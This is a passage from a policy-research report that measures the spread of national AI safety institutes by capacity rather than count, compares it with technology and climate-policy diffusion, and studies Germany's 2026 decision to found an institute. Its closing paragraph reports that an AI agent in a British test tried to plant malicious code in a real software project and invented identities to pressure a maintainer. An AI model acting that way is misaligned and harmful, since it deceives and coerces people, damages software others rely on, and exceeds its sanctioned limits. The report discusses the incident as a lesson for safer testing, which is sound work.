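effective number of institutes = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + s_N²)

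Each c is one institute's capacity score at date t, C(t) is the total of those scores, and each s is an institute's share of that total, c / C(t). N(t) is the adoption count, and C(t) plotted over time is the weighted curve. Since the total equals the count times the average score, the curve can rise because there are more institutes or because existing ones gain capacity.

The effective number of institutes is the number of equally strong institutes that would give the observed concentration of capacity. It equals 1 divided by the sum of the squared capacity shares, a sum economists also use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. If four institutes are equally strong, each share is 1/4, the squares add up to 1/4, and the effective number is 4. If one of the four has nearly all the capacity, the effective number is close to 1. Halving every budget would halve C(t) but leave the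 effective number the same, because the effective number measures only concentration.

### Four countries by budget

Only four institutes have a yearly budget figure that researchers can use even as a rough estimate, so the example uses budgets alone. A dagger again marks a figure that still needs checking against an official document.

| Country | Yearly budget | Basis | Share of total | Share squared |
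|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | $88 million | £66 million per financial year | 0.779 | 0.606 |
| United States | $10 million | Regular appropriation | 0.088 | 0.008 |
| Singapore | $8 million† | S$10 million, from unofficial write-ups | 0.071 | 0.005 |
| Canada | $7 million† | C$50 million over five years | 0.062 | 0.004 |
| Total | $113 million | | 1 | 0.623 |

The effective number is 1 / 0.623, or about 1.6, so the four institutes are about as concentrated as one and a half equal ones. Britain accounts for almost all of the sum of squares.

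News reports of Britain's October 2026 funding pledge can be used to check the exchange rates. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts £120 million to $161 million, and AFP converts it to S$205.2 million. At those rates, the British budget is $88.6 million, the Singaporean budget is $7.8 million, and the effective number is still 1.6. Doubts about what the budgets include matter more than exchange rates.

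| Change to the example | Effective number |
|---|---|
| None | 1.6 |
| Britain at the £60 million planned for 2026/27 | 1.7 |
| United States at $15 million, including one-off money | 1.7 |
| United States at $55 million, the sum for all its host's AI work | 2.3 |

The last row uses the figure for NIST's AI research and measurement from the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding*. Mistaking NIST's funding for CAISI's would make capacity look much less concentrated than it is.

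Logarithmic scaling has an even larger effect. The next table scales the same four budgets with Britain always at 1 and varies only the floor, the budget at which an institute scores 0.

| Scaling | Sum of scores, C | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to budget | 1.28 | 1.60 |
| Logarithmic, floor of $4 million | 1.70 | 2.47 |
| Logarithmic, floor of $1 million | 2.41 | 3.49 |
| Logarithmic, floor of $1,000 | 3.38 | 3.95 |

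With a floor of $1,000, the effective number is almost the same as the adoption count.

It is better to calculate the effective number from the original amounts, because a share of the world's money or staff has a clear meaning. A share of a sum of logarithms changes with the floor, so its meaning is unclear. Researchers can still use logarithms for the weighted curve.

The other nine jurisdictions on the list of thirteen have no usable budget figure. Assuming Britain has the $80 million planned for 2026/27 and the other three countries' budgets stay the same, the effective number for all thirteen would be 2.0 if each of the nine had $1 million a year. If each had $10 million, which one think tank gave as typical in 2024, it would be 5.1. Even at $10 million each, capacity is much more concentrated than a count of thirteen suggests.

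### The count and the total from 2023 to 2026

The table shows the four countries over time, using the loose rule for adoption dates and a fixed rate of $1.33 to the pound. Britain's yearly spending for 2023 and 2024 is not public, so we assume it was already $88 million.

| Date | World count | Count of the four | Combined budget | Average intensity | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
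| End of 2023 | 3 | 2 | $98 million | $49 million | 1.2 |
| End of 2024 | 8 | 4 | $113 million | $28 million | 1.6 |
| End of 2025 | 11 | 4 | $113 million | $28 million | 1.6 |
| Late 2026 | 13 | 4 | $105 million | $26 million | 1.7 |

In 2024 Canada and Singapore joined the count with small institutes. This doubled the number of countries from two to four but raised their combined budget by only 15 percent, so the average intensity fell by 42 percent.

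The early totals depend heavily on the assumption about Britain. If the government had spread its original £100 million evenly over the seven years to 2030, the British budget would have been about $19 million a year in 2023 and 2024. The combined budget would then have been $29 million at the end of 2023 and $44 million a year later. The curve would have been steepest in 2025, when the combined budget rose to $113 million, although none of the four was new that year. The effective number at the end of 2024 would have been 3.4, about twice the figure in the table.

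An even split probably understates the early British budget. A researcher who wants to date the growth in capacity needs the British accounts for those two years more than any other missing budget.

Leaving Britain out gives a very different picture.

| Date | Count without Britain | Combined budget | Average intensity | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 1 | $10 million | $10 million | 1.0 |
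| End of 2024 | 3 | $25 million | $8 million | 2.9 |
| End of 2025 | 3 | $25 million | $8 million | 2.9 |
| Late 2026 | 3 | $25 million | $8 million | 2.9 |

The count triples and the combined budget grows by a factor of 2.5, so the two curves have nearly the same shape. The American, Canadian and Singaporean institutes have similar budgets, so weighting changes little among them. Almost all the difference between the count and the weighted curve in this example comes from one country. Anyone who publishes a weighted curve should therefore also publish one without the largest institute.

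The flat lines after 2024 partly reflect poor data. The Canadian and Singaporean figures are single estimates repeated each year, so they would not show any real change.

### Rises without adopters and falls without closures

In 2026 the world count rose from 11 to 13, but the combined budget of the four countries fell by 7 percent, from $113 million to $105 million. No institute closed. The fall comes from the planned British cut from £66 million to £60 million a year. If nothing else changed, Germany and Malaysia, the two new adopters, would need combined budgets of more than $8 million a year to keep the world total from falling.

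The £120 million that Britain has since promised its institute could reverse the fall in 2026. ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) confirms that the sum was in the Budget. If the government spreads it evenly over the four financial years from 2026/27, the British institute will have about $120 million a year. The combined budget in late 2026 would then be $145 million, 28 percent more than a year earlier, with no new adopter among the four. If the money starts in 2027/28, the combined budget will still fall in 2026 and rise later.

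The American budget could also rise without changing the count if Congress grants NIST's request for more money. But the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) still had its bill in draft on 12 November, so the late 2026 figure stays at $10 million.

A curve based only on budgets can also miss a loss of capacity. When staff left the American center, as the Associated Press reported, the center's budget curve stayed flat, but a curve of filled technical posts would probably have fallen.

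Dividing each budget by that year's largest can move the weighted curve in the wrong direction. By this method, the four institutes' scores add up to 1.28 at the end of 2025 (113 / 88) and 1.31 in late 2026 (105 / 80), a rise of 2 percent even though their combined budget fell. If the British budget rose to $120 million, the sum would fall to 1.21 even though the combined budget had grown. Using the same divisor every year avoids this problem.

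### Counting only institutes above a threshold

A weighted curve counts ten institutes with 10 researchers each the same as one institute with 100. This is reasonable if the ten share the work, but a test that takes 30 people to build may be too large for any of them alone. The curve also overstates the world's capacity if all ten run the same test.

A **threshold curve** keeps the simplicity of a count but includes only institutes above a stated capacity:

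T(k, t) = number of institutes with a capacity of at least k at date t

A researcher chooses k and plots T over time. For the four countries, with Britain at $88 million in the first two years, the results are:

| Minimum yearly budget | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| $7.5 million | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| $10 million | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
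| $50 million | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Adoption doubled in 2024 with no minimum, but with a minimum of $10 million it didn't grow after 2023. Under the low estimate of Britain's early spending, the last row would be 0, 0, 1, 1, and the first large institute would appear two years after the first institute.

The threshold curves and the weighted curve are closely related. If we raise the minimum from zero one dollar at a time and add up the number of institutes that remain at each step, the sum is the combined budget. At the end of 2025, four institutes have at least $7 million, three have at least $8 million, two have at least $10 million, and only Britain has more:

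4 × 7 + 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 78 = 113

The 78 at the end is the part of the total above $10 million, a level only Britain exceeds. Publishing curves for several thresholds therefore gives readers most of the information in the weighted curve, and also shows whether the growth comes from small institutes or from one large one.

Threshold curves need less exact data than weighted ones. The British institute's figure of "100+" technical staff is too imprecise for an exact total, but it shows that the institute meets every threshold up to 100. The American center's range of 18 to 33 people places it above a threshold of 15. It had only around a dozen people in the autumn of 2024, so it crossed that threshold within the following two years without changing the adoption count.

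The drawback is that small differences near a threshold can sharply change the count. For example, the American center's $10 million for fiscal 2026 is only a maximum. If the center received $9.9 million, the number of institutes counted at the $10 million level would halve. A British increase from $80 million to $120 million would not change the table.

Researchers could also move the threshold until the curve has the shape they want. The best protection is to choose the threshold beforehand for a practical reason, such as the smallest team that can test a model, and to publish the curves for half and double that value. If that team has five technical people, as guessed earlier, the minimum budget would be about $4 million. All four countries meet that minimum, so the curve is the same as the adoption count, but doubling it to $8 million excludes Canada.

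### Earlier arrival and wider gaps in technology

Economists have studied a similar difference between adoption and use in the spread of technology. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) examines 25 major technologies, from mechanical spindles to the internet, in 139 countries over two centuries. It estimates when each technology arrived in each country and how intensively the country came to use it.

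Their data record amounts of use, such as tons of steel or the number of computers, and seldom give a reliable date of arrival. They infer it from the shape of the curve. In simplified form, their model is:

log of use = a + b × t + β × ln(t − τ − D) + adjustments for income and general trends

Here t is the year, τ is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag, the number of years between invention and arrival. A longer lag shifts the whole curve to the right. The intercept, a, moves the curve up or down, and Comin and Mestieri use it to calculate the intensity of use. The logarithm makes growth fast just after arrival and slower later. If two countries are otherwise alike, the one where growth is slowing faster must have started more recently.

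This works only if the curves bend the same way everywhere, so Comin and Mestieri also estimated the bend separately for each country. In 94 percent of cases, they found no statistically significant difference from the common value. They discarded estimates that were imprecise or implied that a technology had arrived well before its invention, which left 1,189 of the 1,841 country-technology pairs.

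The average lag was 42 years, ranging from 130 years for spindles to 6 for the internet. Newer technologies had shorter lags. For each year later that a technology was invented, the lag was 0.76 percent shorter in a group of 17 "Western" countries, which includes Japan, and 1.06 percent shorter elsewhere.

But the gap in use widened. For each later year of invention, the intensity of use in other countries fell by 0.50 percent relative to the Western average. The table applies the three regression lines to a technology invented in 1820 and one invented in 1983, the year Comin and Mestieri give for the internet.

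| | Invented in 1820 | Invented in 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical lag, Western countries | 37 years | 11 years |
| Typical lag, other countries | 79 years | 14 years |
| Intensity of use elsewhere, as a share of the Western level | 55 percent | 24 percent |

The difference in arrival dates between the two groups of countries shrank from about 42 years to 3, while the difference in use, measured as a ratio, more than doubled. Someone who knew only the arrival dates would conclude that the groups had nearly converged.

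The decline in relative intensity is fairly robust, ranging from 0.37 to 0.89 percent a year when Comin and Mestieri changed their assumptions about income, the shape of the curves and other details. But the year of invention explains only 11 percent of the variation in intensity outside the West, so individual technologies and countries often depart from the trend.

Comin and Mestieri then used the estimates to simulate incomes, and found that the changes in arrival and use would have widened the income gap between Western and other countries by a factor of 2.9 from 1820 to 2000. The actual factor was 3.9. Differences in arrival explained much of the widening in the nineteenth century, but differences in intensity, which adoption dates leave out, explained the widening in the twentieth.

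AI safety institutes have so far spread in a partly similar way. Malaysia announced its institute less than three years after Britain, but the British budget is around ten times that of Canada or Singapore. It is too early to say whether the gaps are widening, because Comin and Mestieri used curves covering decades, and three years of institute budgets, most of them missing, cannot support the same method. The comparison is also limited because an institute is a single public body, whereas thousands of firms and households decide how much a country uses a technology.

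Their work adjusts for the size of the economy, but the weighted curve should use unadjusted figures, because the amount of testing the world can do depends on absolute capacity. Adjusted figures are useful for studying how seriously a government takes the policy. The American economy is roughly fifty times as large as Singapore's, so Singapore's estimated $8 million is about forty times as large relative to income as the American $10 million.

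### Depth and breadth in climate policy

*Assessing climate ambition through policy outputs* (Ye, 2025) combines the depth and breadth of countries' policies into a measure of "climate policy ambition". The measure covers 35 major emitters, each responsible for at least 0.5 percent of global emissions, from 1990 to 2020. Ambition rose worldwide after the 2015 Paris Agreement and was consistently higher in European countries, while intensity diverged between policy fields.

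Ye also found that actual policy performance had not risen with ambition. A weighted measure can therefore have the same weakness as a simple count if it relies on what governments have adopted rather than what they have carried out. A weighted curve of AI safety institutes built from pledges would have jumped in October 2026, when Britain announced its £120 million, before the institute could have hired anyone with the money.

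The number and intensity of policies can also diverge within one country. Li, He and colleagues (2025), in *Unpacking China's climate policy mixes*, found this divergence among 358 climate policies that China's central government adopted between 2016 and 2022.

Simple counts can still be informative. *Climate policy portfolios that accelerate emission reductions* analyses 3,917 policies in 43 countries from 2000 to 2022, and finds that emissions per unit of GDP fell faster in countries with more climate policies. The number of policies remained a statistically significant predictor after controlling for the policies' variety and the number of sectors they covered. With thousands of policies, differences in strength may partly average out. The thirteen AI safety institutes are too few for such averaging, and one of them has most of the known funding.

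## What weighted curves show about emulation and learning

By late 2026 thirteen jurisdictions had announced an AI safety institute, but Britain accounted for about three quarters of the money among the four with usable budget figures. Emulation is one possible explanation. The governments that opened small offices may have been following their peers, since a government that had learned from the British results would presumably want a laboratory that could produce similar ones.

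This inference assumes that learning leads to large institutes and emulation to small ones. Neither has to be true, so a researcher who wants to separate the two mechanisms needs evidence about more than size.

### What each mechanism predicts

| | Learning | Emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | After results appear, with a lasting effect | Soon after prominent peers act, with a fading effect |
| Capacity | Enough to repeat the work that succeeded, if the money is there | Enough for others to recognise the body as an institute |
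| Design | Keeps what worked elsewhere and drops what failed | Copies visible features such as the name and a seat in the network |
| Response to bad results | Delay, redesign or cuts | Little change |

The timing row follows Shipan and Volden's work on smoking laws, and the others are inferences from the definitions of the two mechanisms. The last row is probably the most useful. If an institute botches a test or loses access to new models, a government has a reason to hesitate only if it is learning rather than emulating.

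Competition makes a different prediction about capacity: governments should react to the size of their rivals' institutes and try to match them.

The reasons for adopting a policy can also change as it spreads. Tolbert and Zucker (1983), in *Institutional Sources of Change in the Formal Structure of Organizations*, studied how American cities adopted civil service reform between 1880 and 1935.† They found that a city's own characteristics helped to predict whether it adopted early, but not whether it adopted late.† They concluded that the first cities wanted to solve problems of their own, while later ones adopted the reform because people had come to expect it of a proper city government.† (Daggers mark details that still need checking, here against the original articles.)

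For AI safety institutes, the equivalent test is whether a country's needs, such as the number of AI developers it has to deal with, predict adoption in 2023 and 2024 but not later. That pattern would fit emulation, but learning could also produce it, because good results from early institutes might persuade governments that had seen no need for one.

Mallinson and Jansa (2025), in *When Is the Right Time to Do a Policy Diffusion Study?*, describe a typical sequence in which innovators try a policy first, regional leaders follow, and sceptical governments join once social norms clearly favour it. Late adopters also tend to have fewer resources, which is part of the reason they waited. We should therefore expect late institutes to be small even if norms had no influence on their size.

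### Small learners and generous imitators

A poor government can read every British evaluation, conclude that it needs a similar laboratory, and still be unable to pay for one. The smaller institute it opens instead will look the same in the budget data as an office opened for show.

A government that could afford a laboratory may also decide that the British one is enough, because repeating a test elsewhere adds less than the first test. The main argument against relying on foreign institutes is that they can stop sharing. Pralle and colleagues point out that Germany will depend on what these institutes choose to tell it until it builds its own capacity.

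Meanwhile, a rich government may match the British budget purely for status. In a weighted curve, this would look like serious learning.

A small institute is weaker evidence of emulation the more often learning governments also open small ones. Suppose that either every later adopter emulated or every one learned, and that we consider the two equally likely at first. If 70 percent of emulators and 60 percent of learners open small institutes, one small institute raises the probability that adopters emulated from 50 to only 54 percent. Ten would raise it to 82 percent if the cases were independent. But if learners open small institutes as often as emulators do, even a hundred would leave it at 50 percent. These shares are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

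### Two processes with the same curve

In a simple example, learning and emulation produce the same weighted curve. A pioneer has an institute with an $80 million budget, and four other governments follow over the next two years.

In the learning version, the followers wait for evidence from the pioneer, which publishes one evaluation a year. The two richer followers act after one evaluation and the two poorer ones after two. Each follower wants to spend $80 million, but its finance ministry limits a new agency to 1 percent of the national research budget. Those budgets are $1,000 million, $800 million, $600 million and $400 million, so the followers spend $10 million, $8 million, $6 million and $4 million.

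In the emulation version, nobody reads the evaluations. The pioneer holds a summit every year. The two richer followers announce institutes at the first summit, and the two poorer ones at the second. Each follower pays for an office that looks respectable by its own country's standards, and the four offices cost $10 million, $8 million, $6 million and $4 million.

| | Start | After one year | After two years |
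|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption count | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Combined budget | $80 million | $98 million | $108 million |
| Average intensity | $80 million | $33 million | $22 million |
| Effective number of institutes | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

Every figure in the table is the same in both versions, so better budget data would not help tell them apart. A researcher would have to see what happens when something else changes.

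| Change | Combined budget after two years, learning | Combined budget after two years, emulation |
|---|---|---|
| None | $108 million | $108 million |
| Spending limit rises to 3 percent | $164 million | $108 million |
| The pioneer publishes nothing | $80 million | $108 million |
| The pioneer holds no summits | $108 million | $80 million |

Real events rarely separate the causes so clearly. In May 2024, Britain published test results for several leading models, governments met at the Seoul summit, and Singapore and South Korea reportedly announced their institutes. From those dates alone, a researcher can't tell whether the test results or the summit mattered more to the announcements.

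### Event history analysis

Political scientists usually test explanations of adoption with event history analysis. It estimates the probability that a government adopts a policy in a given year, provided it has not already done so. Berry and Berry brought the method into the field in 1990 with a study of American state lotteries, and according to Mallinson and Jansa, hundreds of studies have used it since. For AI safety institutes, a simple version would be:

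h = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b₁ × need + b₂ × results + b₃ × peers)))

Here h is the probability that a government sets up an institute that year. Need could be the number of AI developers in the country, results could be the number of evaluations published so far, and peers could be the number of governments that already have an institute. The constant a sets the starting level, and each b measures how strongly a factor raises the probability. A large b₂ would be evidence of learning, and a large b₃ would be evidence of emulation.

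A government leaves the data once it has adopted. With 30 candidates, as in the invented example for the S-shaped curve, the yearly rates are as follows.

| Year | Candidates left, loose rule | New adopters | Rate | Rate under the strict rule, doubtful cases out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 30 | 3 | 10 percent | 3 percent |
| 2024 | 27 | 5 | 19 percent | 17 percent |
| 2025 | 22 | 3 | 14 percent | 0 percent |
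| 2026 | 19 | 2 | 11 percent | 4 percent |

Under the loose rule, 17 candidates have not adopted by the end of the observation period and are right-censored. Event history analysis includes them when estimating the effects by using the probability of going that long without adopting. For example, a government with a 10 percent chance of adopting each year has a 66 percent chance of going four years without doing so.

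Standard models assume that every remaining candidate will adopt eventually, which seems unlikely for AI safety institutes. A "cure model", named after medical studies in which some patients never relapse, also estimates which candidates will never adopt. Mallinson and Jansa recommend it mainly for policies whose spread has levelled off. They warn that a government the model classifies as a permanent non-adopter may still adopt if its politics change.

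A bigger difficulty in applying the model to institutes is that the numbers of evaluation results and peer adopters have risen together. The cumulative number of British and American evaluations at the end of each year from 2023 to 2026 was 0, 2, 5 and 11, while the loose adoption count was 3, 8, 11 and 13. The two series correlate at 0.9, so the model could hardly separate their effects. Counting only a government's close allies as peers would help, because the number of allies with institutes differs between governments in the same year.

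### Separating the opening from the budget

An event history model treats Britain's announcement and Malaysia's as the same kind of event. To study size as well, a researcher can estimate one model for whether a government opens an institute and another for how much capacity it gives it:

expected capacity = p × m

Let p be the probability that a government opens an institute and m the average capacity of the institutes that open. Suppose p is 10 percent and m is $10 million, so the expected capacity is $1 million per government. Pressure from allies might double p, and convincing test results might double m. Either change would raise expected capacity to $2 million, and only separate models of p and m would show which one occurred.

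The model for m could currently be fitted to only four usable budgets. It would also apply only to governments that chose to open an institute. These governments are probably keener on the policy than the rest, so their budgets are a poor guide to what the others would spend.

Another option is to divide the policy into parts. Boehmke (2008), in *Approaches to Modeling the Adoption and Diffusion of Policies with Multiple Components*, gives the example of rules on pain management, for which an expert group recommends eight measures. It is hard to say whether a state with three of the eight has adopted the policy. He compares three ways to analyse such data:

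- **Separate models:** Each component gets its own event history model, so every factor can have a different effect on every component.
- **A pooled model:** One model covers all the components. The researcher can assume that a factor has the same effect on all of them, or let some effects differ.
- **A combined model:** The model asks only whether a government adopts any new component in a given year. A government stays in the data after its first step, so the researcher can study both adoption and later expansion.

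For an AI safety institute, the components could be an official body, a seat in the international network, a testing team and a published evaluation. Emulation should spread the official body and the seat first because other governments can see them easily. A testing team is less visible, so its spread would be better evidence of learning.

With three explanatory factors and a constant, separate models for the four components need 16 estimates, while a fully pooled model needs 4. Pooling is attractive with only thirteen institutes, but Boehmke warns that it can hide opposite effects. For instance, network membership might encourage a government to open an office but discourage it from hiring testers, since partners would share their results. A pooled model could combine the two effects into one estimate near zero. Boehmke suggests starting with separate models and pooling only the effects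 that prove similar, but the institutes don't provide enough data for that.

### Which governments copy which

Event history models can show that governments responded to earlier adopters, but learning also implies that they copied the successful ones. Some researchers test this by comparing governments in pairs. Gilardi and Füglister (2008) explain the method, which Volden introduced to diffusion research in 2006, in *Empirical Modeling of Policy Diffusion in Federal States*.

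Each row of data covers two governments in one year, with one as the possible copier and the other as the possible model. The outcome is 1 if the copier adopts a policy that the model already had the year before. In one of Gilardi and Füglister's invented examples, Zurich changes from policy 1 to policy 2 in 2002. The Zurich–Geneva pair gets a 1 because Geneva already had policy 2, while the Zurich–Schwyz pair gets a 0 because Schwyz had policy 1. Researchers don't observe the influence itself, so they look for patterns in which pairs become more similar.

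Volden applied the method to children's health insurance programmes in the American states. He found that states tended to copy states with similar politics, populations and budgets, and above all successful ones, which suggests learning. Gilardi (2010) used pairs of countries to study cuts in unemployment benefits. He found that right-wing governments responded more to the electoral consequences of reforms elsewhere and left-wing governments more to their policy effects.†

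If policies have a numerical score, the outcome can be 1 when the copier moves closer to the model:

|copier's score now − model's score last year| < |copier's score last year − model's score last year|

Capacity data can help identify which earlier adopter a government used as a model. With yes-or-no data, opening an institute makes a government more similar to every earlier adopter at once. With capacity data, it can make the government more similar to one and less similar to another. Britain's budget is $80 million and the United States' is $10 million. Suppose a government with no institute opens one with a budget of $70 million. Its distance from Britain falls from $80 million to $10 million, but its distance from the United States rises from $10 million to $60 million. This suggests that Britain was the model. A new institute with $10 million would move the government closer to both.

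The researcher also needs a measure of success that doesn't just reward size. In their study of Swiss health insurance subsidies, Gilardi and Füglister compared each canton's generosity with the level they would expect given its premiums, number of recipients and use of federal money. A similar adjustment for institutes could divide published evaluations by staff. With credit for joint reports split, Britain has 6.5 reports for roughly 100 technical staff, and the United States has 4.5 for about 25 staff of all kinds. The American center looks more successful per staff member, but Britain has published more in total, so the two measures give opposite predictions about which institute a learning government would copy.

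The pairwise method has a known bias when a policy is either present or absent and adoption keeps rising. Only a government that already has the policy can serve as a model, so any feature common among early adopters will seem to attract imitators. If early adopters are mostly rich, for example, governments may wrongly appear to copy rich countries. Boehmke, whose work Gilardi and Füglister summarise, recommends leaving out pairs whose policies are already the same. In his simulations, this correction made false findings of diffusion much less likely.

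Pairs can also make a small dataset look large. Thirteen institutes form up to 78 pairs of an earlier and a later adopter, but these all come from the decisions of at most twelve later adopters.

Similar designs don't prove that one government influenced another, and influence can occur without making designs alike. Das and Guha checked whether public registers of government AI systems resembled each other more when they were launched within two years of each other. They found no significant pattern and no clear geographic clusters. They also caution that registers may be alike because governments face the same administrative problems. They argue that researchers need evidence of direct links between adopters, such as borrowed templates or technical assistance, to identify a mechanism.

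### How results change as more governments adopt

Even a good model can produce misleading estimates if a researcher fits it too early in a policy's spread. Mallinson and Jansa took 83 policies that at least 42 American states had adopted, and estimated the same event history model repeatedly, adding more years of data each time. For lotteries, the first run covered 1964 to 1973, by which time five states had adopted them. The second run added 1974, when Maine adopted, and the last ended in 2013, with 44 states.

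The estimated effect of neighbouring states' adoptions changed substantially until about 20 states had adopted, and then usually levelled off. Only 22 of the 83 policies had any run in which the effect was significant at the 5 percent level, and for some policies its significance remained erratic. For protections for victims of sex crimes during criminal proceedings, the effect wasn't significant with 30 adopters, then became significant, lost significance with 40, and regained it with 48. The influence of ideologically similar states on laws against hazing was significant only when the data had 16 to 19 adopters.

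Some early results did last, such as the effect of neighbours in the lottery data, which became significant in the second run and stayed significant. Mallinson and Jansa used the same general set of factors for all 83 policies, so their estimates are not reliable findings about any single policy. But they got very similar results with another common type of event history model, so the instability does not depend on which of the two models a researcher uses.

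AI safety institutes are still well below 20 adoptions, with 13 under the loose rule and seven under the strict rule without doubtful cases. The model Mallinson and Jansa used has ten explanatory factors, which would leave 1.3 adoptions per factor under the loose rule. At the average pace of 2025 and 2026, the loose count would reach 20 in about three years.

Mallinson and Jansa think emerging policies are worth studying, and twenty adoptions is not an official minimum. But they ask researchers to present early findings as findings about early adopters. Researchers publishing a study of institutes now could perhaps explain why Britain, Japan and Canada acted, but they should not claim to know what will persuade the next ten governments.

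### What weighting changes

Weighting institutes by capacity changes what a researcher has to explain. Governments emulating one another could explain why the count rose rapidly in 2024, but not why so few rich governments tried to match Britain's capacity.

Weighting also changes the measure of how much evidence governments could learn from. At the end of 2024 the loose count was eight, but only the British and American institutes had published an evaluation that meets the counting rule. A government deciding in early 2025 therefore had eight examples of how to set up an institute but only two of what an institute could find out. A study that measures learning by the number of earlier adopters will overstate the evidence that government had.

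Weighting does not change the order of events. Eight of the thirteen jurisdictions had announced an institute, or something close to one, before November 2024, when the British and American institutes published the first qualifying evaluation, so those eight governments could not have been responding to such reports. This timing is better evidence against learning from published evaluations than the small size of their institutes is. They could still have learned from other evidence, such as how quickly Britain had recruited experts, or from results that Britain shared privately.

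Weights also do not show why a government acted. To learn that, a researcher has to read what officials and their advisers wrote before the decision. Germany is the best recent example.

### Why Germany founded an institute

Germany decided to set up its institute eight weeks after the British institute published its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, but people had been asking for a German institute since before the assessment was published.

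| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | Germany endorses the Seoul Statement of Intent, which supports the creation of such institutes |
| March 2025 | Kira, a German centre for AI risks, lobbies for an institute |
| October 2025 | A group of researchers proposes one with a broad mandate |
| 13 April 2026 | Britain publishes its assessment of Mythos Preview |
| 7 May 2026 | A letter in the German parliament's lobby register cites British tests of Mythos |
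| 8 June 2026 | The National Security Council decides to create the institute |
| 31 August 2026 | The government formally announces that the institute has been established |

Several documents from these weeks suggest learning. The letter of 7 May, *Europäische KI-Cybersouveränität* (2026), argued for action on the grounds that the British tests had shown Mythos carrying out complex attacks on company networks by itself. *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026), a position paper by the digital industry association Bitkom, cites the British assessment in its first footnote. According to dpa-AFX's *Bundesregierung gründet KI-Sicherheitsinstitut*, the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said the institute's experts should quickly test new models such as Mythos.

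Bitkom also based its argument on the British institute's record. It noted that Britain had hired leading researchers within eleven weeks and that other departments now regularly asked the institute for advice. Bitkom also thought that companies give the institute access to unreleased models because they benefit from its expertise.

Other evidence points to emulation. According to Pralle and colleagues, the German decision implements the Seoul commitment. That commitment predates every evaluation in the British and American count. The lobby register entry for Kira's *AI Security Institute* (2025) contains a request for a body "on the international model", made more than a year before Mythos. Bitkom (2026) welcomed the decision the day after it was made, saying it brought Germany level with Britain, the United States and France.

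The Decoder quoted Bitkom as wanting to follow Britain "as closely as possible", which could reflect either emulation or learning. Bitkom also based its proposed budget on the British example, asking for at least €100 million for the first two years and at least €75 million a year after that. But it wanted the government to release the money only as the institute recruited top experts, a condition that would make little sense if the aim were prestige.

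Bitkom also wanted to depart from the British form where German law required it. The British institute is part of a ministry, while Bitkom proposed a federally owned company exempt from the rule that stops federally funded bodies from paying more than the civil service. An imitator concerned with appearances would have less reason to look for another legal form that achieves the same result.

Unlike the British arrangement, the government's first one relies on two existing agencies with enforcement powers, the federal cybersecurity office and the Federal Network Agency. Pralle and colleagues worry that companies may share less with an institute run by agencies that can use the information against them.

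A shared shock is another possible explanation. Mythos had alarmed people partly because it found security flaws that had gone unnoticed for decades, and dpa-AFX mentioned those discoveries rather than the British tests. In *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, Wählisch (2026) links the wider German interest in an institute to a public debate about attacks on the financial system. Germany might have reacted to the model in much the same way even if Britain had never tested it.

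The British assessment was also mainly evidence about the model. It showed that AI systems could carry out certain attacks, but not that having an institute made Britain safer. Learning, as defined here, requires evidence about how the policy worked. Bitkom's points about recruitment and access meet that requirement more clearly than the test results do.

Domestic interests also played a part. Munich, Berlin, Darmstadt and Saarbrücken competed to host the institute, and the Saarland offered to cover its rent for a time. In its register entry *Schaffung eines AI Safety Institut* (2026), the AI industry association KI Bundesverband called for both an institute and German and European cyber defence technology, which its members might sell.

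Mythos seems to explain the timing better than the Seoul commitment, because the government had left that commitment unfulfilled for two years. The commitment and the foreign examples better explain why Germany chose a new institute instead of expanding its cybersecurity office. This judgement is based on public documents, most of them by lobby groups whose reasons may not have been the government's.

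The weighted curve can't yet account for Germany, because nobody has published its institute's budget. Only three of the more than 80 items in the digital ministry's part of the 2027 budget mention AI in their descriptions, according to netzpolitik.org's *Bund verschleiert KI-Ausgaben*. If Germany gave the institute the €75 million (about $87 million) a year that Bitkom wants, the combined budget of the institutes with usable figures would rise from $105 million to $192 million, and the effective number of institutes would rise from 1.7 to 2.6. Both figures would hardly change if the institute used only borrowed staff, though the adoption count is thirteen in either case.

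The early signs of capacity are also ambiguous. dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026) noted that the institute began work without a photo opportunity, which would be unusual for a body created mainly for show. By late October the cybersecurity office had still not tested Mythos itself, according to mobiFlip's *Bundesregierung*, a short article on the government's answers to parliament. That could reflect a lack of staff or a lack of access to the model.

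Germany's response to British mistakes may be better evidence of learning than its budget. In July 2026 an AI agent in a British test tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and invented identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The British institute had deliberately given the agent internet access and was not actively monitoring it. Wählisch recommends that the German institute strictly control outside access, continuously monitor its tests and have serious incidents reviewed independently. If the German institute adopts such rules and cites the British incident, that will be direct evidence of learning about how to run an institute. Researchers would still need the National Security Council's papers to explain the decision of 8 June itself.
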